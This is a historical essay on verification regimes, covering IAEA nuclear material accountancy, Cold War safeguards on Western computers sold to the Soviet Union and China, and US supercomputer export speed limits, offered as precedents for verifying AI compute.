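Nuclear safeguards inspectors have a different task from counting weapons. A country may own tonnes of uranium for its power stations, and the inspectors have to show that all of it is still in peaceful use.

The IAEA's Statute came into force in July 1957 and gave the agency the job of promoting nuclear energy and a role in checking that countries used it peacefully. Its early safeguards agreements covered only particular items, such as a single reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required member countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA wrote a standard agreement for these countries, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

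In a booklet on its methods, the IAEA (1985) explains that INFCIRC/153 is mainly concerned with nuclear material and only secondarily with the buildings that contain it. The agreement's technical aim is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of material to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors can raise the alarm if plutonium is missing and the state can't account for it. They do not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone meant to build one.

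The agency inspects plants to test the hypothesis that material has been diverted. The booklet compares this to airport security, where officers check every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. For each type of plant, IAEA staff list how an operator could remove material, how the operator might hide the loss, and what anomaly this would leave in the records or at the site. They then choose inspections that should reveal the anomaly.

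### How material accountancy works

Material accountancy relies on the fact that matter does not vanish. If inspectors know how much plutonium was in a building at the start of the year, and how much came in and went out, they can calculate how much should be left.

The state gives the IAEA the design of each plant and a declaration of the nuclear material it holds. The plant is divided on paper into "material balance areas", with boundaries drawn so that staff can measure everything that crosses them. Inspectors check the opening stock. From then on, the operator keeps a running account, adding what arrives and subtracting what leaves. The state reports these changes to the IAEA, which keeps its own accounts.

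Inspectors check these figures by weighing containers, measuring the radiation that the contents give off, and sending samples to the IAEA's laboratory for chemical analysis. When there are too many containers to check them all, they pick some at random. They also look for specific tricks, such as an operator replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing fuel from a neighbouring area just before a count. To detect borrowing, they sometimes visit both areas at the same time.

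Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material while they are away. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last measurement, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again if the seal is intact. Cameras record movements in places such as spent fuel pools. Workers sometimes break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. Inspectors measure the contents again to check whether any material is missing.

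To close the balance, the operator usually stops production for a few days, cleans out the equipment, and measures and labels everything on site. Inspectors verify the result and compare it with the books:

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

At a power station, the material is sealed inside fuel assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors count objects, much as an auditor of AI chips would. The gap between the records and the count should be zero. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the gap is almost never zero, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors then have to judge whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. If the IAEA cannot verify that nothing has been diverted, its Director General informs the Board of Governors, which can take the matter to the United Nations Security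 Council.

Inspecting a plant that made fuel from low-enriched uranium typically took 70 to 80 person-days a year, and inspecting one that handled plutonium or highly enriched uranium took up to 600. In 1982 the agreements in force allowed about 43,000 person-days of inspection in total, but the IAEA and its member states had agreed on only about a quarter of that.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

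The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude the possibility of making a bomb, allowing for losses during processing. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the main figures, together with the time within which inspectors should detect a loss of that size:

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
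|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The deadlines roughly follow the time a government would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, though the match is not close for plutonium. The IAEA estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so the parts might be ready weeks before an inspector noticed the loss. The agency also wanted a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate below 5%. It acknowledged that physics alone does not determine such numbers and that it had chosen them by "technico-political judgement and consensus". In that respect they resemble the seven and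 three inspections of 1963.

### Eight tonnes of plutonium

Accountancy is most difficult at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract its plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, the uncertainty in its annual balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

An even larger amount could go missing without reliably setting off an alarm. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, inspectors who want a 5% false alarm rate have to set the alarm at 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms. But a real loss of 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to lower the measured loss as to raise it. The loss has to be twice as large, about 263 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of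 detecting it.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. As Lyman reports, Miller applied the same formula to the large plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan and got 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. He concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at plants of this size. After reviewing American government plants, GAO had already warned in *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding* (1980) that enough material for a weapon could disappear and go undetected for a long time.

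The IAEA's 1985 booklet already contained a partial answer. The agency acknowledged that in a few large plants it aimed to detect losses of several significant quantities rather than one, but said inspectors might still catch a smaller diversion "with lower probability". That probability can be very low. In the example above, an operator who took 8 kilograms of plutonium, one bomb's worth, would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing was missing, so the annual balance is close to useless for detecting a loss of that size.

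More frequent balances are a better answer. If the plant drew up a balance every month, each would cover about 667 kilograms. At 1% uncertainty, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kilograms, just under three significant quantities, and would detect it much sooner. This does not remove the problem, because an operator could take a few kilograms each month and a badly calibrated instrument would make the same error every time. Frequent balances are also expensive if the plant has to stop and clean its equipment for each one. The IAEA was therefore developing "near-real-time" accountancy, which estimates how much material is in the pipes while the plant is running.

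The agency also relied on methods that do not depend on measuring plutonium to within 1%. At reprocessing plants, it monitored the spent fuel with cameras, sealed valves and containers, and kept inspectors present or on call around the clock. An operator taking plutonium would have to evade these safeguards as well as hide the loss in the accounts. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the IAEA's case, but inspectors still have to rely on measurements after a suspicious camera recording or a broken seal. They can easily check a sealed container again, but plutonium dissolved in complex, shielded piping is much harder to measure.

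Accountancy later had mixed results, and large discrepancies lasted for months or years at plants that inspectors knew well. At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made plutonium fuel, the amount unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator blamed powder stuck inside the equipment, and the IAEA wanted the equipment cut open to check. After a public dispute and a $100 million clean-up, the operator said in 1996 that the figure was below 10 kilograms. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium for about eight months before anyone noticed, although the plant's owner and European inspectors had claimed in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. The first warning came from the staff who kept the nuclear accounts. Neither case appears to have been a diversion.

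### The declared plants

Even perfect accounts would have covered only what a state had declared. On paper, INFCIRC/153 went further by requiring states to submit all their nuclear material to safeguards and giving the IAEA the right and duty to ensure that they did. But it contained no specific procedure for checking that a state's first declaration was complete. The IAEA called this omission "both noteworthy and easy to understand", because it read its Statute as not allowing it to look for secret nuclear activities in member states.

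Inspectors could look for signs of a secret plant at the sites they were allowed to visit. If uranium left a declared plant for an undeclared one, for example, the loss might show up in the accounts. The agreement also allowed special inspections if the information from a state and from routine visits was inadequate. But a secret plant supplied with undeclared uranium would cause no discrepancy in the declared accounts. In the 1980s, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material.

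## Inspecting Western computers in the Soviet Union and China, 1968–1984

While the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors near its missiles, it let Western engineers into some of its computer rooms to report on how Soviet staff used the machines. The engineers worked for the companies that had sold the computers, and the buyers had accepted their presence as a condition of sale. These "safeguards" are the closest historical precedent for verifying AI compute, because the computers' locations were already known and the engineers were there to check what they were calculating. The historian Mario Daniels reconstructed the system, largely from American diplomatic cables, in an article reprinted in *Einblicke / Insights* (Bellotti, Daniels and Shin, 2024).

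### Why Washington sold

Around 1970 the United States had about 63,000 computers in use and the Soviet Union 5,000 to 6,000. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories built 800 computers in 1970, while American companies built 16,000. Soviet leaders wanted large Western machines to modernise planning and industry, so President Nixon could offer computer sales in exchange for cooperation during détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. American companies also wanted the business at a time of growing trade deficits, and they faced competition for it from British, French and Japanese manufacturers.

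The danger was that the same machines could help Soviet scientists design nuclear weapons or break codes. American officials compared computers by their processing data rate (PDR), measured in millions of bits per second. Daniels gives figures for the main cases:

| Computer | Soviet user | PDR | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 (the largest Soviet model) | Various | 13 | – |
| ICL 1906A | Serpukhov physics institute | 44 | Approved, 1971 |
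| IBM 370/158 | Kama River truck plant | 44 | Approved, 1974–75 |
| Two IBM 370/158s | Intourist travel agency | 88 | Refused, 1975 |
| IBM 370/145 | Intourist travel agency | 24.5 | Approved, 1976 |
| Control Data Cyber 76 | Moscow weather centre | 723.5 | Refused, 1977 |

The first case involved the institute at Serpukhov, which ran the world's largest proton accelerator. In the late 1960s it began negotiating for two computers from the British company ICL, though it was more interested in a faster American machine, the Control Data 6600. Officials in Washington feared that Soviet scientists would use either model for nuclear test calculations. In November 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission drew up the first list of possible safeguards, but American agencies could not agree whether they would work. The United States refused to license the Control Data machine in the summer of 1970 and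 vetoed the British sale in CoCom that November.

The British prime minister, Edward Heath, then took the matter up with Nixon. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards and the Defense Department opposed it, so the decision was left to Nixon, who agreed to the sale in May 1971. As Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1971 vol 820 c209W* (1971) records, Heath told Parliament that the contract, worth over £5 million, would include conditions to ensure that the institute used the computers "solely for peaceful purposes".

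According to a report in *Science* that Daniels quotes, the Soviet government accepted these conditions "without demur". Eight years earlier it had refused to allow more than three test-ban inspections a year. Daniels attributes the difference to how badly the Soviet Union wanted the computers. It probably also helped that the visitors would see only one computer room, and that the buyer needed some of these visitors there anyway to keep the machine running.

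The Nixon administration turned this one-off bargain into a policy in *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974). It raised the PDR limit for simplified licensing from 8 to 32 million bits per second. Officials would review faster computers case by case and approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". Buyers of these faster computers, and of some slower ones, had to accept safeguards in the sales contract.

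### What the contracts required

The terms varied by machine. The most detailed surviving set comes from a task force that studied IBM's proposal to computerise bookings at Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. Maurice Mountain, the Defense Department official who later estimated the American lead in electronics, chaired the task force. Its report accompanies *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975), in which Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defence, told the commerce secretary that he had "serious doubts" about the sale. The US government refused the system IBM had proposed, but a year later approved a smaller one on similar terms.

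IBM's Western staff would live at the site for at least three years, and longer if Intourist was not yet using the computer for its own work at least 75% of the time. They had the right to enter at any hour and to see all the equipment, wherever it was. After they left, an IBM representative would visit every month.

Intourist had to run IBM's operating system unmodified, because the system automatically recorded how the computer spent its time. Every month Intourist had to send the American embassy in Moscow a report showing how many hours each processor had spent on bookings, software development and maintenance, and how many it had stood idle or switched off. The report also separated the hours when IBM staff were involved from the rest. An IBM representative had to countersign it and certify that he had been present when the computer produced it. IBM could also ask for the documentation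 of any program running on the machine. If the American government thought that more than 25% of the running time was inadequately explained, Intourist had to provide more information.

Daniels describes a more intrusive measure, the "core data dump", under which the buyer recorded all of a computer's calculations and gave the records to the American embassy for intelligence analysts to examine. He thinks the contracts for the Kama truck plant and the airline Aeroflot probably included this, but the Intourist proposal did not. Mountain's task force mentioned analysing data from the computer's daily operations only as a more secure alternative that would cost the American government money indefinitely. The embassy may therefore have often received only totals of hours, which would show how busy a computer had been but little about its calculations.

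The task force also wanted to limit what Intourist received. IBM had proposed 48 disk drives, and the task force recommended starting with 24. The drives were two generations ahead of anything the Soviet Union was known to make, and someone could easily move them to another computer. IBM could keep no more than four months' supply of spare parts at the site and had to take back any major component it replaced. It could train only six systems programmers, and only in what they needed to run the software it supplied. Intourist had to promise not to re-export the equipment.

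If Intourist broke the terms, or could not explain a suspected diversion to military work, the United States could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop supplying parts, software and maintenance. Components in large computers of the time often failed, so the machine would gradually have become unusable. This was a serious threat to a travel agency that needed to take bookings every day, but it would have deterred a weapons laboratory less if the laboratory needed only one long calculation, which it might finish before the parts ran out.

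The companies had to pay for the safeguards. ICL spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year at Serpukhov, where its engineers stayed on site. In CoCom, the West German delegate calculated that five years of monthly visits to a computer worth 4 million Deutschmarks would cost 180,000 Deutschmarks, or about 5% of its price. His British colleague said that ten years of quarterly inspections would wipe out the profit on a sale. American officials thought both were exaggerating and replied that safeguards were "not a cost issue but a security issue". IBM also objected to asking its employees "to engage in surveillance".

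### Few machines, and engineers who had to be there

These checks were feasible because the computers were few, large and installed at addresses written into their contracts. Daniels builds his history around five major cases, and the other large systems sold to the Soviet Union were smaller. With so few computers to check, an embassy could read the monthly reports and a company could post engineers abroad.

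The buyers also depended on the sellers after delivery. IBM's engineers needed access to the computer to repair it, so their presence was useful to Intourist as well as to the US government. IBM also supplied the operating system that kept the records and the spare parts that made the penalty effective. A government inspecting computers that its own companies had not built would have had none of these advantages.

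Even so, Mountain's task force warned against relying on safeguards at many sites. Safeguards could reduce the risk of diversion at each site but not remove it, so the chance that at least one buyer would cheat unnoticed rose with every sale. For example, if the chance was 5% at each of ten independent sites, the chance of at least one undetected case would be about 40%.

### What the engineers could not see

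In 1971 a panel of experts advising the White House was fairly confident that any secret work worth doing on the Serpukhov computer would be noticed. It thought such work would not be worth the trouble unless Soviet scientists could take about 25% of the computer's capacity for two years or more. Foreign specialists at the institute would probably notice if that much time went missing from legitimate research. The panel thought a smaller diversion would not matter much, and it did not claim that the checks could detect one.

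Intourist was a harder case. Its system would have two processors, one taking bookings and the other preparing reports and standing by in case the first failed. The booking computer had to handle the busiest hour of the day, so it would have spare capacity at other times. The standby computer could do substantial scientific work by itself, and an observer watching only from outside would have "very little chance" of noticing. The task force thought IBM's accounting software and monthly reports would give "some chance" of detecting a large diversion of the standby computer's time.

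The task force saw no way to prevent the KGB from using the computer. The KGB had received a daily computer listing of newly arrived tourists since 1961, and a faster booking system would help it follow them. Its searches would run alongside normal bookings and use the same data. An IBM engineer could check every serial number and watch the computer print a list of hotel guests without knowing who would read it. The contract's limit on running time would not prevent this either, because the KGB's searches would look like Intourist's own work.

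The task force also considered changing the hardware so that the computer would be useless for designing weapons. Weapons calculations, unlike bookings, needed floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers. IBM estimated that disabling it would cost about $50,000, but Intourist's machine would then have been unique and unable to use IBM's normal software updates. Soviet engineers could also have reversed the change fairly easily, because the instructions for floating-point arithmetic came on a small disk supplied with every computer in the series. Slowing the arithmetic down instead would have meant rewriting software at a cost of about $3 million. The task force concluded that no feasible change to the processors would provide a safeguard.

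The proposed treaty caps on AI chips rest on the same idea. It failed in the Intourist case, even though booking travel and designing bombs require very different kinds of arithmetic.

### A tenth of a second

In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Hydrometeorological Centre in Moscow, one of three main centres in a worldwide weather network. The centre's Soviet computer had a sixteenth of the computing power of a regional centre in Montreal, and American meteorologists expected to benefit from better Soviet forecasts. But the Cyber 76 was one of the most powerful computers on the market, and the American military used the same model for nuclear weapons design, missile tracking and codebreaking.

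Control Data offered stricter safeguards than any previous seller. An engineer and a systems analyst would live in Moscow, and the analyst would hold the only copy of the code for an operating system written specially for this machine. If anyone tried to run different software, the computer would stop and record the attempt. The company would also monitor the machine continuously from the United States over a communications line.

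The National Bureau of Standards assembled 26 government computer experts to examine the plan. In June 1976 they reported that no "technically viable or economically feasible safeguards" existed for this computer and unanimously recommended refusing the licence. They argued that Soviet programmers could split a military calculation into 100-millisecond runs that nobody could detect but that together would be strategically significant. The Commerce Department refused the licence a year later.

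Control Data called this argument "specious". The Soviet programmers would have to run 12,000 secret jobs a day to obtain ten hours of computing a month in this way, and the company said it could easily find those jobs in its records. It estimated that American nuclear work needed 450 hours on a Cyber 76, which would take almost four years to obtain at ten hours a month.

Daniels sees the move from 25% of capacity to a tenth of a second as a sign of worsening relations with Moscow. Politics surely mattered, but the Cyber 76's speed also gave officials a good reason to abandon the old threshold. A quarter of the Serpukhov computer's capacity over two years is 4,380 hours of work. Judging by PDR, which is only a rough guide, a Cyber 76 could do that work in about 270 hours, or 1.5% of its time over the same two years. Control Data's own example of ten hours a month adds up to 240 hours in two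 years, close to the amount the 1971 panel thought might be worth stealing.

Whether the engineers would have noticed depends on how the programmers hid the work. Control Data was probably right that thousands of separate jobs would stand out in the records. But if the programmers had built the secret calculation into the weather model, the records would have shown only weather jobs taking a total of 20 minutes longer each day. To find the calculation, the analyst in Moscow would have had to know what every part of the model was for.

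### The end of Soviet sales

Other critics thought that even perfect monitoring would miss the main danger. The Defense Department panel under J. Fred Bucy wanted to control know-how rather than products. In its February 1976 report, the panel argued that Soviet programmers and technicians would learn from using an advanced computer every day, whatever the task, and that nobody could take this knowledge back. Control Data replied that it was selling an application of technology rather than the technology itself.

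Bucy's panel also objected to relying on the seller's employees. A company that reported a violation might lose a customer, and its staff in Moscow had no diplomatic protection against retaliation by the authorities. The Toshiba and Kongsberg affair, in which the sellers were the offenders, later supported this objection.

The panel's report mentioned no case in which a Soviet buyer had broken a safeguards agreement, and Control Data told Congress in 1977 that none ever had. This is only modest evidence that the safeguards worked, because the sellers did the monitoring and could have missed a small diversion. But the critics had no evidence of cheating either, and based their argument mainly on what a buyer could do.

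By the late 1970s their view had prevailed. The Defense Department adopted the Bucy panel's recommendations in 1977, and a senior official, William Perry, told Congress that computer safeguards "are not effective". According to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021), the Export Administration Act of 1979 directed officials to judge exports by their potential strategic applications rather than their intended use. Safeguards did little to help an exporter pass this test, because they could provide evidence only of what a buyer had done. By the end of the decade, sales of the largest computers to the Soviet Union had gradually stopped.

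### China and the resident technician

Chinese officials were much less willing to accept inspection. CoCom had brought back stricter rules for China in the late 1960s, partly to hinder its nuclear programme. In 1974, *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* required China, like other communist buyers, to say who would use controlled goods and for what purpose. A week later, Nixon adopted a policy that treated China and the Soviet Union alike in American controls on computer exports.

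The American company Burroughs tested this policy in February 1975, when it proposed selling a B-7700 computer to a Chinese state trading company. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, explains that the buyer planned to use it for many purposes, including hydraulic engineering and metallurgy. American officials would therefore have required strict on-site checks, which China would not accept. They refused the licence in September 1975, the same month they turned down the larger Intourist system. When Deng Xiaoping complained that December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told him that the United States would not sell a computer performing ten million operations per second to either China or the Soviet Union.

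The French subsidiary of Control Data had more success with the Cyber 172, which Gong considers as sophisticated as the B-7700. The Chinese buyer wanted it only to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. A single use was easier for an inspector to check, but it did not make the computer less useful for military work, since seismic processing also needs fast arithmetic.

At first the buyer declined to say who would use the machine. The State Department eventually accepted a letter with "most, if not all, of the pertinent information" in place of the formal statement it required from the Soviet Union. In March 1976 the Commerce Department proposed restricting the computer's use for at least three years, which the Chinese also rejected. Two months later Control Data suggested a technical service agreement that would keep one of its employees at the site for 18 months, with the possibility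 of later visits. The buyer agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer.

The United States approved the sale on 20 October 1976. Calling the inspector a service technician probably made his presence easier for China to accept, but he would have been able to verify much less than IBM's staff at Intourist, who could enter at any hour and were to stay twice as long. Political considerations helped the sale win approval despite this weaker verification. The French government had been pressing for a decision, and American officials described the approval, which came about a month after Mao Zedong's death, as a gesture of support for China's new leaders. The computer did not arrive until September 1979.

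By then the United States was no longer trying to treat the Soviet Union and China equally. In January 1979 President Carter assured Deng that an advanced computer would present no problem if the commerce secretary certified it for civilian use, and suggested a long-term lease as a way round the controls. Later that year the Defense Department changed its guidelines so that it could approve computers for China that it would refuse to the Soviet Union. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom's members agreed to favour China too, although Japan still wanted them to examine safeguards carefully. In 1982 Japan and the United States agreed to approve sales to China of the Hitachi M-180 and the IBM 3033, both of which Gong describes as powerful enough to assist nuclear development. Washington's view of China had changed more since the refusal of the B-7700 than its ability to check what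 a Chinese computer was calculating.

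## Supercomputer speed limits, 1984–2006

In the 1970s Western officials decided one sale at a time which computers the Soviet Union could buy, and relied on the sellers' engineers to watch how buyers used them. During the 1980s and 1990s the United States moved from judging individual machines to setting a speed limit, above which an exporter needed a licence or had to arrange safeguards. Officials could work out a computer's speed from its specifications, but ordinary computers kept getting faster and exceeding the limit.

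### The Supercomputer Safeguard Plan

The American company Cray Research began selling supercomputers in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s Japanese companies were building them too, so the United States could no longer control the supply alone. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to regulate supercomputer exports jointly. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) calls this agreement the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan. It supplemented CoCom's rules by covering sales to non-communist countries as well.

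At first the plan relied on a list of about ten of the fastest computers, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The governments added new models that exceeded 100 MFLOPS (millions of FLOP per second). The Commerce Department settled the conditions of each sale informally with the manufacturer. These conditions could include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it.

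Johnston thinks the system worked until the mid to late 1980s because early supercomputers were large, few and dependent on their makers. They often needed liquid cooling and special power supplies, so a buyer could not easily move one. Manufacturers could keep track of the few they had sold, and buyers needed their help long after delivery, as with the computers sold to Moscow in the 1970s. Goodman and colleagues knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

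The safeguards also gave some buyers a reason to build their own machines. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed a Cray X-MP under conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers then used parts that anyone could buy to build parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. In 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, whose 64 processors had a combined peak speed of 1,500 MFLOPS, more than nine times that of the original Cray-1.

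### From a list to a number

American manufacturers complained that they could not predict decisions made under unpublished rules, and that Japan enforced the plan less strictly. In 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to define a supercomputer. The department first proposed a threshold of 160 MFLOPS, the theoretical peak speed of a Cray-1, and later a three-level scheme, but neither became a final rule. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on a limit in a new unit, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), roughly equivalent to MFLOPS.

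| Date | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | List of about ten machines; new models added above 100 MFLOPS | Unpublished agreement with Japan |
| December 1988 | 160 MFLOPS | American proposal |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 MFLOPS, with safeguards depending mainly on the destination | American proposal |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | American proposal |
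| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | In force |
| January 1996 | 2,000, 7,000 or 10,000 MTOPS, depending on the country and the buyer | In force; announced October 1995 |
| 1999–2003 | Several further increases | In force |

By 1993, the 195 MTOPS limit covered some workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that year, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, attribute the lower figure to Japanese objections, while Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

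The 1996 rules divided the world into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan. They needed one to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to the second, which included Latin America and much of Asia. The limit for the third, which included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. The rules effectively banned sales to the fourth, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

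### What MTOPS measured

The MTOPS figure, formally called composite theoretical performance, was calculated rather than tested. The formula took the rate at which each processor could carry out operations, adjusted it for word length (the number of binary digits the processor handled at once), and combined the results for all the processors. It gave less weight to how quickly data moved inside the machine and did not account for software. American limits on AI chips since 2022 also use calculated performance.

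Two computers with the same MTOPS rating could therefore perform very differently. In a weather model, each processor might calculate conditions over one area and then need results from neighbouring processors before taking the next step. A purpose-built parallel computer had fast internal connections for this. The networks that linked ordinary workstations were 10 to 100 times worse in how much data they carried and how long messages took to arrive, so the workstations' processors could spend much of their time waiting for results.

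The network hardly mattered for other tasks that could be split into independent pieces, such as some kinds of image analysis. A group of linked computers, called a cluster, worked well for these. Goodman and colleagues cite studies in which about 16 workstations matched more tightly integrated machines on many applications.

The regulations rated each workstation separately. Suppose that in 1995 a buyer acquired 16 workstations rated at 500 MTOPS each. Their ratings would add up to 8,000 MTOPS, more than five times the limit at the time, but none would count as a supercomputer. The buyer could make them work together with free software from the internet. A limit on the combined rating would not have solved the problem, because 8,000 MTOPS greatly overstated what the cluster could do for weather forecasting. Officials would also have needed to know how the buyer planned to connect the computers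 after delivery.

### Which computers could governments still control?

Goodman and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to choose the limit. They argued that a speed limit made sense only if three things were true. Some important military calculations had to require a fast computer, some hostile country had to be capable of using the results, and governments had to be able to control the machines. To judge the last of these, they looked at how easily officials and manufacturers could track a computer and supervise its use:

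- *Size*: a buyer could move a desktop or rack-mounted computer easily and run it without a special room.
- *Number sold*: manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.
- *Dependence on the vendor*: a manufacturer that sold and serviced its own machines knew where they were, but one that sold through dealers might not.
- *Price*: below about half a million dollars, many university and company departments could buy a computer from their own budgets, which made the market much larger.
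- *Ease of upgrading*: if owners could add processors themselves, they could turn a permitted computer into a restricted one without the manufacturer knowing.
- *Age*: one manufacturer reported that customers removed half of its machines within four years, and second-hand buyers were harder to trace.

The Silicon Graphics Challenge did badly on most of these counts. The company had sold several thousand, many through other firms, and owners could add processors without help. A comparable Cray machine, the CS6400, could accept new processors while it was running. Both manufacturers were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could not know how fast each one had become.

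Goodman and colleagues assumed that it took about two years for enough machines to spread and a second-hand market to develop. They therefore judged computers below 4,000–5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable in mid-1995. They expected this level to rise to about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

They then looked for military uses above that level. One group of uses, mainly research and development, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore defensible in 1995, but by their forecast it would remain so for at most about two years. They also noted that a fixed problem needs less computing power as software improves, a difficulty that also arises with AI.

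GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an audit for Congress, criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had argued that control would cost too much but had not estimated the cost. They had also examined only American military uses, although they had been assigned to assess what other countries could do with the machines as well. The principal author replied that the government did not collect enough data for such an assessment. These gaps are serious, particularly because the administration cited the study so often. But the Challenge still illustrates the problem, since its manufacturer could locate a machine without knowing its current speed.

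The limits that took effect in 1996 did not follow the study closely. The limit for military buyers in Russia and China was 2,000 MTOPS, although Goodman and colleagues already considered computers up to at least twice that speed uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit. By contrast, the 10,000 MTOPS limit for second-tier countries was above the speed at which the first group of military uses began.

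### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In February 1997 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Press reports put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS. The United States had refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell computers to the same ministry, and Silicon Graphics had no licence for its sale.

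The head of Silicon Graphics said that Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science. His company had not realised that the buyer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was Chelyabinsk-70 under another name. It could have learned this from a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters or from the institute's own website, both of which identified the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility.

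IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the number of computers at 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States asked for the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

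Before these sales, a mathematician from Arzamas-16 had helped write a paper on how to control such computers. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) came out of a joint American and Russian project. According to Johnston, it suggested relaxing American export limits while letting US officials monitor detailed logs of how Russian buyers used the machines. Such logs might have revealed weapons work at a declared site, but they would not have helped with a sale the American government did not know about.

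In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for the American company Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, China. The computer went back to the United States that November. There were also reports that China had bought hundreds of computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added processor boards to raise them above the 2,000 MTOPS limit. American agencies told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had made illegal upgrades of this kind. Such upgrades were clearly possible, but the reports about China remain unproven.

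The speed limit correctly required a licence for the Chelyabinsk-70 sale, because the computer ran at 4,500 MTOPS and the buyer was a weapons laboratory. The mistake was in identifying the buyer, which the government had left to the exporter since 1996. The United States learned of the sale only because Mikhailov boasted about it. Under the previous limit of 1,500 MTOPS, Silicon Graphics would have had to apply for a licence whoever the buyer was, and officials might well have recognised the institute's name. The case therefore counts against the 1996 reform more than against speed limits in general.

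### Notification and end-use checks

Congress responded in a defence law that Clinton signed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country such as Russia or China. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check every such computer after delivery.

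GAO found that these post-shipment checks could confirm a computer's location but not its use. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a buyer could easily conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no specific training in computers. These checks were much weaker than the resident engineers and monthly reports proposed for Intourist in 1975. Experts could verify use by examining data inside the machine, but GAO expected this to be expensive and intrusive.

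Some licences allowed officials to make short-notice visits, read computer logs or monitor a machine remotely. Commerce officials said they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring and no longer reviewed logs. They regarded monitoring as the exporter's responsibility. China refused all post-shipment checks for years and reportedly agreed to them only in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors either, but they carried out the checks themselves and passed on the results.

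Exporters' records were also incomplete. One company told GAO that it sold computers to firms abroad, which resold them to buyers the company could not identify. Another listed the end use of several computers as "resale". An inspector would not have known where to find these machines.

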